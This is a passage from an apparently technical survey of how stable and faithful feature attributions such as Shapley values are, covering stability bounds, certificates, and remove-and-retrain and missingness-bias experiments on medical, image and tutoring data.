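For a model with $L=1$ and 16 features, changing the input by 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.1, but under the baseline or marginal rule, the bound on the change in attributions is $1\times2\sqrt{16}\times0.1=0.8$. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 0.56 above the average and the whole difference is attributed to one feature. Moving all of it to a different feature would change the attributions by $0.56\sqrt2$, or about 0.79, which is within the bound. A doctor therefore cannot use the bound to confirm that the leading reason is reliable.

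The true change can be much smaller than the bound. For a linear model under the marginal rule, each attribution changes by the feature's coefficient times the change in the feature. No coefficient can exceed $L$ in absolute value, so the attributions in this example change by at most 0.1, an eighth of the bound.

The theorem is even less informative for an actual removal. Setting a feature to its baseline also changes the input, so the same formula applies. If the features are standardized and a laboratory value lies one standard deviation from the mean, replacing it with the mean is a change of 1, and the bound rises to 8. But if the model outputs probabilities, a limit of 8 already follows from the fact that no $f(x_S)$ can change by more than 1.

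Correlation weakens the guarantee further under the conditional rule. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for $M$. If two standardized features have correlation $\rho$ and the rest are independent, it simplifies to $M=\tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. With $B=1$, the bound of 0.8 becomes 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and infinite at 1. In a simulation with two identical features, the observed changes were larger under the conditional rule than under the others, but finite. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative, because they use the model's steepest slope anywhere.

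The theorem suggests that training a less steep model can make explanations steadier. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, tends to lower $L$. On data about 4,898 white wines with 11 features each, Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with more weight decay had steadier Shapley values under all three removal rules, with hardly any change in test accuracy. Attributions also became steadier on a set of photographs, but the strongest penalties could reduce accuracy there.

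Using a different summary technique may help too. The factor $2\sqrt d$ also applies to the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset equal weight. But a second bound in the same paper differs between the two. It implies that if no prediction moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the Banzhaf values move by at most $2\varepsilon$, however many features there are. This limit is 0.2 in the 16-feature example. The drawback is that Banzhaf values need not add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with everything removed.

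### Changes to the model

Retraining without a feature changes the model and not the input, and the second theorem covers this case. For two models $f$ and $f'$ and the same person,

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2\le h\times\max|f-f'|.$$

The maximum covers every conceivable input under the baseline and marginal rules, but under the conditional rule it covers only realistic inputs, meaning those the data distribution can produce. If a hospital compresses a 16-feature model and the two versions never differ by more than 0.01 on a realistic patient, their conditional Shapley values differ by at most 0.08. The same bound holds under the other rules only if the versions also stay within 0.01 of each other on patients who could not exist. When a removal rule creates unrealistic inputs, models that agree on all real data can receive different attributions.

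The conditional rule therefore involves a trade-off. It has the weaker guarantee when the input changes and the stronger one when the model changes.

The stronger guarantee gives a loose limit for the model with a duplicated measurement. Suppose every feature averages zero and ranges from −1 to 1, and $x_3$ is independent of the other two. For a person with all values 1, retraining $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.7x_3$ without $x_2$ shifts the credit of $x_2$ to $x_1$ under the marginal rule, so the attributions move a distance of 0.71. The theorem's limit is 3.5, because the two models' scores can be up to 1 apart on impossible inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

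Under the conditional rule, the value of either copy determines the other, so whichever comes first in the random order receives the full 1.0. Each copy therefore receives 0.5 on average in both models. The attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 before and after retraining, and $x_3$ remains the leading reason. However, $x_2$ receives 0.5 even in a model that never uses it. The attributions stay the same only if the analyst keeps $x_2$ in the list of features. If the analyst removes it, all of its credit passes to $x_1$, which becomes the leading reason.

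Exact duplicates are less common than near-duplicates, such as two noisy measurements of the same quantity. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study models of the form $(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two such measurements. If the noise is small, varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 barely changes the scores or the conditional Shapley values. However, moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 doubles the marginal Shapley value of the first measurement and reduces that of the second to zero.

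They also prove a tighter limit on average changes. The conditional Shapley values of two models differ by no more than the models' scores do, when both differences are measured as a root mean square over the data. If the scores differ by 0.01 on this measure, the attributions differ by at most 0.01, with no factor of $2\sqrt d$. Because the limit applies to an average, any one patient's explanation may change more. For marginal Shapley values, strong dependence between features can rule out any such limit.

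### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the stability of conditional attributions is an advantage depends on what an attribution should describe. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the dispute over whether unused features should receive credit the "indirect influence" debate. Critics find such credit paradoxical, but supporters value it because a model can use a feature indirectly through correlated features.

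The mortality model that Chen and colleagues trained on national survey data does not use body mass index. When they added the index to the list of features to explain, the conditional rule assigned it credit, and the other features became relatively less important. They point out that this could help an auditor detect that a model depends on a sensitive feature its developers deliberately left out, though a simple correlation analysis could also show this.

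According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for the conditional rule in risk management because the marginal rule uses unrealistic inputs, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, the score is $10(x_1-x_2)$, and both features measure the same quantity with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The scores have a standard deviation of only 0.14, yet a person whose measurements are both about 1 receives marginal attributions of about +10 and −10, which almost cancel. These attributions describe the formula accurately, but a reader would wrongly conclude that there were two strong influences on this person's score.

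People who use explanations may not share this objection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested Shapley variants with analysts in high-stakes settings. The variant that draws every absent feature independently produces more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal rule. The analysts still rated it the clearest, although a clear explanation can mislead.

Feature importance under the conditional rule is still hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for it and says that existing software provides none with established guarantees. The paper uses the conditional rule but says that the choice of rule "is not a settled matter".

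Some proposals avoid choosing between the marginal and conditional rules. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) unifies the two by breaking the Shapley value into parts. Chen and colleagues changed the model instead. In their gene-expression experiment, the original model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. When they replaced it with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over the group, the marginal rule recovered more of the true genes and did about as well as the conditional rule on the original model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

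Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend grouping dependent features and treating each group as one player in the Shapley calculation. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same answer, and that answer has the conditional rule's stability. In the duplicated case, both rules give the pair an attribution of 1.0. Real groups are rarely fully independent, so the two rules will usually still disagree somewhat.

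When grouping features does not resolve the choice between the marginal and conditional rules, the marginal rule seems better suited to questions about what happens when a deployed model loses an input. The conditional rule can give credit to a column that the model never reads, which would suggest that losing the column matters even though it would not change the model's output. The conditional rule is more informative for judging whether the reasons will stay the same after retraining on the same features.

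### Certificates for selected features

The bounds on attributions start from the scores, while certificates start from a selection of features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest attributions. The model receives the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines the selection as having hard stability with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ of the missing features never changes the predicted class.

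Many selections fail this test. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives a pneumonia example in which the model receives the top quarter of a chest radiograph, and adding one 28-by-28-pixel patch significantly changes its confidence.

Proving hard stability for an ordinary network would require checking every possible addition. Xue and colleagues avoid this by changing the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability $\lambda$, sets the others to zero, and averages the model's class probabilities. Adding one feature to the selection matters only in the copies that keep it, a share $\lambda$ of the total, and it can change a probability there by at most 1. So each added feature moves any averaged probability by at most $\lambda$. In the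 worst case, the leading class loses $\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda$. If their averaged probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the prediction is safe up to the radius

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\lambda=1/8$, the radius is 3.2, which certifies the addition of any three features. With $\lambda=1/4$, the radius is 1.6, which certifies the addition of any one feature. Since the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, $\lambda$ must be 1/2 or less to certify the addition of a single feature.

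The same formula applies to missing features. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from the complete input, $r$ is the number of features that a tester can set to zero without changing the prediction. Xue and colleagues call this decremental stability and define it for features outside the selection, but their proof works for any features. The formula therefore guarantees prediction stability, including under structured removal, as long as the removed group is no larger than the radius and its features are set to zero.

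Averaging over every possible mask of 64 patches would take $2^{64}$ runs of the model. Xue and colleagues derive all the masks from one shared random number, so that 64 runs give the exact average. They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a dataset of tweets. The certified radii were larger for removals from the complete image than for additions to a selection, because a model is usually more confident when it is given more of the image. The radii were still modest, and at $\lambda=1/8$ none can exceed four of the 64 patches. When the researchers searched 250 images directly for changes that would alter the prediction, they often found none, even when changing as much as half of the image.

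Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the model sees only part of each input. The loss grew as $\lambda$ fell. It was larger for ResNet50, a convolutional network, than for a vision transformer or RoBERTa, a text transformer, even though the researchers had fine-tuned all three on masked inputs. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that wanted it would have to use that version and accept its lower accuracy.

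Jin and colleagues replace the requirement that every addition be harmless with a measurement of how many are. Let $S$ be the selection, and draw $S'$ at random, with equal probability, from all the sets that contain $S$ and at most $r$ further features. Their soft stability is the rate

$$\tau_r=\Pr\left[\hat y(x_{S'})=\hat y(x_S)\right],$$

the probability that the addition leaves the predicted class the same. A rate of 1 is hard stability.

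The certification algorithm draws $N$ such sets, runs the unmodified model on each, and reports the share that keep the prediction. By a standard inequality for averages, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 10 percentage points at 90 per cent confidence ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$), $N = 150$ runs are enough, regardless of the number of features. For example, an image with 196 patches, 49 of them selected, still needs only 150 runs, although there are 529,544 possible additions of up to three patches.

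The paper also offers a sampling test for hard stability. If 22 random additions all keep the prediction, then at 90 per cent confidence no more than 10 per cent of additions would change it. If 150 additions all keep it, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent at the same confidence. Unlike the certificate from smoothing, this test allows for some additions that change the prediction.

In tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets, sampling gave informative guarantees for additions of up to about 100 of a photograph's 196 patches. The smoothing certificates cover at most $1/(2\lambda)$ patches, which is two when $\lambda=1/4$. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP selections had the highest stability rates and random selections had the lowest. On the tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Smoothing with $\lambda$ of 1/2 or more, which is much milder than a useful hard certificate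 requires, often raised the stability rate, especially for convolutional networks, and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The rate can be high despite important failures. About 98 per cent of the additions of up to three patches add exactly three. If every single-patch addition changed the prediction but no larger one did, $\tau_3$ would still exceed 99.9 per cent. As a stricter alternative, Jin and colleagues mention calculating a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest. They also warn that statistical certificates may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

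Drawing sets with equal probability poorly reflects how clinical data go missing. If 20 features are outside the selection and three of them form a laboratory panel, only one of the 1,351 possible additions is exactly that panel, so 150 draws would probably miss it. But the inequality holds for any distribution the tester can sample from. A hospital could draw patterns of missing values from its own records, remove those features from complete cases, and count how often the prediction stays the same. With 150 independent draws, it could estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points at 90 per cent confidence for the patients and patterns it sampled.

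### Certificates for the scores

Hard and soft stability certify the prediction for a given selection of features, not the attribution scores. Two methods that select the same quarter of the features therefore get the same certificate, even if their scores and rankings within that quarter differ completely. Stability also doesn't show that a selection is informative, since selecting every feature is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

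*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values under the marginal rule. The algorithm sorts subsets of features into branches by which features they contain. For each branch, it bounds the least and the most that feature $i$ can add, then takes the weighted sum of these bounds across branches. Splitting the branches further tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value. They meet immediately for a linear model, but reaching that point can take exponentially long for a network with many features.

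The bounds eliminate the error from sampling subsets, but the attributions still depend on the background records that supply the replacement values. In the credit experiments by Hwang and colleagues, this dependence was large enough to change the leading feature. With a fixed background, a tester could calculate bounds before and after removing a feature. If an attribution lay between 0.20 and 0.24 before and between 0.10 and 0.15 after, it would have fallen by at least 0.05.

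*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) examines whether the scores of the top-ranked features are clearly separate from the rest. In a test of LIME on 50 cases from the Churn dataset, the top six features formed a separate group in about 60 per cent of cases, but the top four did so in only about 30 per cent. Listing more features can therefore make an explanation more reliable, if the reader ignores their order.

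## Experiments that retrain the model after removal

In 2018, researchers usually checked an image attribution with a deletion test, which removes the pixels ranked most important and measures how much the trained classifier's confidence falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that confidence may fall only because the gaps themselves skew the prediction, an effect Jain and colleagues later called missingness bias. Hooker and colleagues instead proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains a new model on images with the same kind of gaps before measuring the loss of accuracy.

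### Remove and retrain

The tester first trains a classifier and computes attributions for every image in the training and test sets. In each image, the tester replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new classifier from random weights on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the top-ranked pixels are the important ones, accuracy should fall further than when pixels are removed at random.

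Hooker and colleagues ran this procedure with ResNet-50 on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They compared 18 attribution methods at five levels of removal, from 10 to 90 per cent of pixels. They also ran a reverse test that kept the pixels ranked most important. The two tests together produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

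With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network classified only 0.5 per cent of the test images correctly. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent on clean images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information. Even with retraining, accuracy fell further on Birdsnap, from 66.65 to 38.12 per cent, perhaps because bird species differ in finer details.

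Most of the basic attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than random order. Plain gradients measure how steeply the output changes with each pixel. Integrated Gradients averages those slopes along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative signals while tracing the output back to the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad computes their variance. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

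| Order of importance | Top 90% removed (low is good) | Top 10% kept (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41 | 53.38 |

VarGrad ranks best in the first column and worst in the second. Hooker and colleagues gave less weight to the second test because most methods scored within a narrow range, but later researchers took the contradiction as a sign that something other than attribution quality was affecting the scores.

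### A test with a known answer

To check the procedure itself, Hooker and colleagues generated data in which they knew the important features. Each case has 16 features and a label $y$:

$$x=\frac{az}{10}+d\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\text{ if }z>0.$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random, while $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in $a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features in different proportions.

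They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no $z$. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking had been good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12, which were 75 per cent of the features.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining misjudges the ranking. But the early fall also shows that the original model depends on the 12 features. They contain $\eta$, and least squares uses them to subtract that noise from the four informative features. Removing them brings the noise back, but a retrained model can do without them because it can learn to cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

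The main objection to ROAR as a test of explanations is that the retrained model is not the one that the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed inputs may have been useless or the remaining inputs may contain the same information.

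Duplicate columns can even make a correct attribution score worse than a random order for tree-based models, which are common in medicine and credit. Suppose two columns are identical and a decision tree uses only one of them. A correct attribution ranks that column first, but removing it doesn't reduce the accuracy of a retrained tree, because the tree can use the copy instead. A random order may remove both columns sooner and so score better. For such models, Hooker and colleagues advise recomputing the attributions after every retraining, which they did not find necessary for deep networks.

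### Evidence that survives because of its sign

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result on three smaller image datasets and traced much of it to negative attributions. Suppose 100 radiographs show a shadow, 70 from patients with heart failure and 30 from patients with pneumonia. The model treats the shadow as evidence for heart failure, so it receives a positive attribution in the first group and a negative one in the second. Removing pixels in order of attribution, highest first, deletes the shadow from the 70 heart failure radiographs and leaves it in the other 30. The share of radiographs with the shadow that come from pneumonia patients therefore rises from 30 to 100 per cent, and a retrained model can learn to associate the shadow with pneumonia.

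Ranking pixels by the absolute size of their attributions avoids the problem. Hooker and colleagues had already seen a sign of this problem when squaring the attributions made the basic methods do slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining only the network's last layer. This keeps the model closer to the original and can be 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three small datasets. They count this as evidence for the test because theory predicts it, but Integrated Gradients had an advantage because it measures each pixel against the same baseline that replaces the removed pixels. On ImageNet with a transformer, its ranking of pixels was almost indistinguishable from a random one.

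### The shape of the mask

A perfect attribution can also fail the test because the position of the removed pixels can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The retrained classifier can then use the position of the blank area to predict the side, so its accuracy does not fall.

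They describe the leak in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled the gaps, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add beyond the filled image, and it is zero if the image shows exactly where the holes are. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the pixels hold no information, the mask holds one bit, and the third term is zero, so the left side is one bit, which is enough to classify every image correctly.

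The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the masks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, another small network could identify them almost without error.

Rong and colleagues therefore developed ROAD (remove and debias), which disguises removed pixels by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.9 and the diagonal ones all 0.6, the new value is 0.8. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a model cannot learn to recognize the averages.

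They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Among the versions of Integrated Gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad now came first in both orders and VarGrad came last. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on larger photographs.

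The new filling also made retraining less important. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, up from 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Skipping it may not work for structured removal. Rong and colleagues measured how well the filling hid the removal of randomly chosen pixels, which usually have intact neighbours. If a tester removes a whole lung, averaging from its edges produces a large smooth patch that a model could easily recognize.

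Another compromise is to retrain the model once for all removals. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, then removes no more during evaluation than was missing during fine-tuning.

### A preference for blurred maps

The shape of the holes still affects accuracy when the holes are disguised. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two random masks on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. After retraining with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 61.95 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.33 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle. At 30 per cent removal, the figures were 72.69 and 43.84 per cent. Neither mask depends on the model, so the rectangle gets a much better ROAR score without explaining anything. The gap also indicates how much harder structured removal is for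 a model to handle than scattered removal.

Real attribution maps can also score better because of the same effect. Song and colleagues passed maps through a Gaussian blur or a filter that spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels. Neither filter uses the image or the model, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model. The team made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The other filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the differences were small.

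Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve while the attribution loses all connection to the model. Suppose the label is the first of two coin tosses. Depending on the model, half of the explanations mark the first toss as important and half mark the second. Removing the marked toss leaves the label readable in half of the cases. If a filter makes every explanation mark the first toss, removal makes the label unreadable in all cases and the score improves, although the explanations no longer depend on the model.

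The blurred maps were not necessarily worse explanations of real networks, because blurring can average out noise and so rank the pixels more accurately, even though it adds no information. Still, the maps' smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, so a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, which may partly explain why those two methods did well. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's smoothness along with its score.

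### Changes in the attributions after retraining

ROAR measures how accuracy changes after retraining, but it does not compare the old and new attributions. The normalized movement rate makes that comparison. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, apply this measure, which they had introduced a year earlier. The tester ranks the features, removes the top one from the whole dataset, retrains the model and ranks the remaining features again. The process continues until only two features remain. For $d$ features, the rate is

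$$\text{NMR}=\frac{1}{d-2}\sum_{t=1}^{d-2}\frac{M_t}{M_t^{\max}},$$

where $M_t$ is the total number of places that the remaining features move at step $t$, and $M_t^{\max}$ is the total if their order reversed completely. A rate of 0 means that the order never changed.

Salih and colleagues used nine measurements from heart scans of 2,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict each person's sex. Many of the measurements overlap. For example, stroke volume is the volume of a full ventricle minus its volume after contraction. Five kinds of model each reached about 84 per cent accuracy, but their SHAP rankings differed greatly in stability.

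| Model | Normalized movement rate |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 |
| Decision tree | 0.43 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.58 |

In the decision tree, for example, the top feature was the mass of the left ventricle. After Salih and colleagues removed it and retrained the model, the other eight features moved 16 places in total. A complete reversal would have moved them 32 places, so the rate for the first step is 0.5. The last step compares only two features, so its rate must be 0 or 1. In the decision tree these two swapped, which accounts for about 0.14 (1/7) of the final rate of 0.43. Changes among the least important features can therefore make up a large part of the result.

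DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes the measure in its online catalogue and interprets large shifts as a sign that the attribution method lacks robustness. But retraining also changes the model, so a correct ranking may have to change too, as in the earlier example of one measurement recorded in two units. The rate also includes variation from retraining, which a tester can measure by retraining several times on all the features.

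Salih and colleagues then replaced the nine measurements with four uncorrelated combinations of them. Four of the five models ranked the combinations identically, which supports the view that correlation caused much of the earlier disagreement. Combining measurements is a poor remedy for missing data, however, because each combination can draw on all nine measurements, so losing one measurement could affect every combination.

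Their newer index, the Modified Informative Position, uses the same series of removals to produce a single ranking. Each step divides a feature's position by the number of features left, and the feature's score is the sum of these fractions up to its removal. Low scores indicate important features. In the decision tree, left ventricular mass ranked first of nine at the first step, so it scores 1/9, or 0.11. The right ventricle's full volume ranked third of nine and then first of eight, so it scores 3/9 + 1/8, or 0.46.

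Salih and colleagues tested the index by comparing rankings with the published sizes of the differences between men's and women's hearts. The decision tree's original SHAP ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with this benchmark, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.61. Nine features make 36 pairs, and the new ranking puts four more of them in the benchmark's order than the original did. The benchmark describes the population, not the model, so a closer match does not show that the new ranking is more faithful to any of the trained trees.

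### Removing features by theme

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) combined structured removal with retraining in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*. Their XGBoost model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, using 13 features grouped into five themes. They used two datasets from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. With all features, the AUROC was 0.777 on the 2012 dataset (18,022 students) and 0.786 on the 2009 dataset (2,062 students).

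Padi and colleagues removed one theme at a time and retrained the model. The table compares the resulting loss of AUROC with each theme's total attribution, calculated here by summing its features' mean absolute SHAP values.

| Theme | Features | Attribution, 2012 | AUROC loss, 2012 | Attribution, 2009 | AUROC loss, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | 2 | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.041 |
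| Earlier accuracy and practice | 4 | 0.74 | 0.044 | 0.86 | 0.036 |
| Response speed | 2 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 0.41 | 0.013 |
| Time since earlier practice | 2 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Position and session | 3 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The theme of earlier accuracy and practice has the largest total attribution in both datasets, but losing question difficulty does more damage. One likely reason is that the retrained model can still partly infer a student's ability from other features. Summing absolute attributions also overstates a theme's influence when its features push a prediction in opposite directions. Someone who used these totals to decide which data source most needed a backup would choose the wrong one.

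Testing one theme at a time can also understate the risk of losing several. In the 2012 data, the five highest-ranked features all belong to the first three themes in the table. Removing those five together lowered the AUROC by 0.130. The losses from removing each of the three themes separately add up to only 0.107, even though those tests removed eight features in all, so the themes must partly substitute for one another.

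Removing the features SHAP ranked highest hurt performance more than removing random ones at every number of removals tested. With five features removed, the 2012 AUROC was 0.647 under the SHAP ranking and averaged 0.750 under random removal. Two rankings that take less computation did about as well as SHAP. One was based on how much each feature improved the trees, and the other on how much shuffling the feature hurt performance. The results support using a sensible importance ranking but give little reason to prefer SHAP.

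The removal test also exposed a programming error. To measure a skill's difficulty, an early version of the model averaged all answers to questions on that skill except the one being predicted. If seven of ten answers were correct, this average was 6/9 for a student who had answered correctly and 7/9 for one who had not, so the trees could use the feature to recover the label during training. Skill difficulty received about 36 per cent of the total attribution, and the test AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until Padi and colleagues corrected the calculation.

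The study also allows a comparison of prediction and attribution stability. A tutoring program cannot know how long a student will take to answer the current question, so Padi and colleagues trained another version of the model without response time. The AUROC fell only to 0.771 in the 2012 data and 0.775 in the 2009 data. In the 2012 data, the other 12 features kept the same order, although response time had ranked fifth. In the 2009 data, where it had ranked third, only two neighbouring features near the bottom swapped places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.993. These rankings average over thousands of predictions, and Padi and colleagues did not test the stability of individual students' explanations.

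## Experiments that remove features from a fixed model

To test how an installed model performs without a feature, the tester has to remove the feature without changing the model. But the removal may affect the prediction in ways unrelated to the information lost. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show this in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* with a brain MRI scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumour". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

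As Sridhar and colleagues blacked out more of each scan, the model's predictions erred increasingly towards "healthy". This happened even when the researchers left the central patches visible, where tumours are most likely to be.

### Measuring missingness bias

Let $p_k$ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $p'_k$ the share after the tester has removed each feature with some fixed probability. Missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

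$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_k p'_k\ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}.$$

It is zero when the shares agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 complete scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy", but only 25 "tumour" and 75 "healthy" after masking. The bias is

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.50}+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.50}=-0.173+0.304=0.131.$$

The brain MRI classifier scored 0.118, averaged over masking levels from none of the scan to 15/16 of it.

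The formula compares totals, so it misses changes that cancel. If 25 of 100 scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and 25 others switch the other way, the bias is zero although half of the predictions have changed. The bias can also be nonzero for a model that behaves sensibly. Suppose the model classifies 70 of 100 complete scans as healthy, and a mask then hides everything. The model's best option is to give every scan a 70 per cent probability of being healthy, so "healthy" becomes the top class for all 100 and the bias is $\ln(1/0.7)=0.36$. Values at heavy masking levels therefore mix the artificial effect with the ordinary loss of evidence, and a tester should report the flip rate next to them.

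### Origins in photographs

Jain and colleagues could more easily separate the effect of the mask itself from the effect of lost evidence because they worked with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they blacked out half of each photograph at random, a convolutional network classified many of them as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". These classes resemble the mask, so lost evidence cannot explain the shift. A brain scan classifier has no such classes, so the same kind of error would appear as an ordinary diagnosis. If that diagnosis were "healthy", it could also be because the mask had hidden real evidence of disease.

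Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred photograph often still shows what the object is.

The bias also affected attributions. LIME hides random groups of patches and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the score. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the convolutional network, the top-ranked patches under two different colours overlapped barely more than two random selections would. A deletion test could not reveal the problem, because removing patches in LIME's order flipped predictions about as fast as removing them in random order. With a transformer that skipped the removed patches, removing them in the order of the model's own LIME ranking flipped predictions fastest, as it should.

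### A comparison on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran a similar comparison on medical scans. They used 1,022 samples from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, each showing one breast labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and tested the explanations on the other 116. The model processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

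The study compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout build a map from the transformer's attention weights, so the map is the same for every diagnosis. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR weight the attention by the gradients of one diagnosis's score. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use such gradients to weight the network's internal activations instead.

For each map, Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and computed the deletion area. They used four removal rules: black patches, white patches, patches filled with the scan's minimum intensity, and attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the patch. The table gives the deletion areas (lower is better) for four of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis.

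| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
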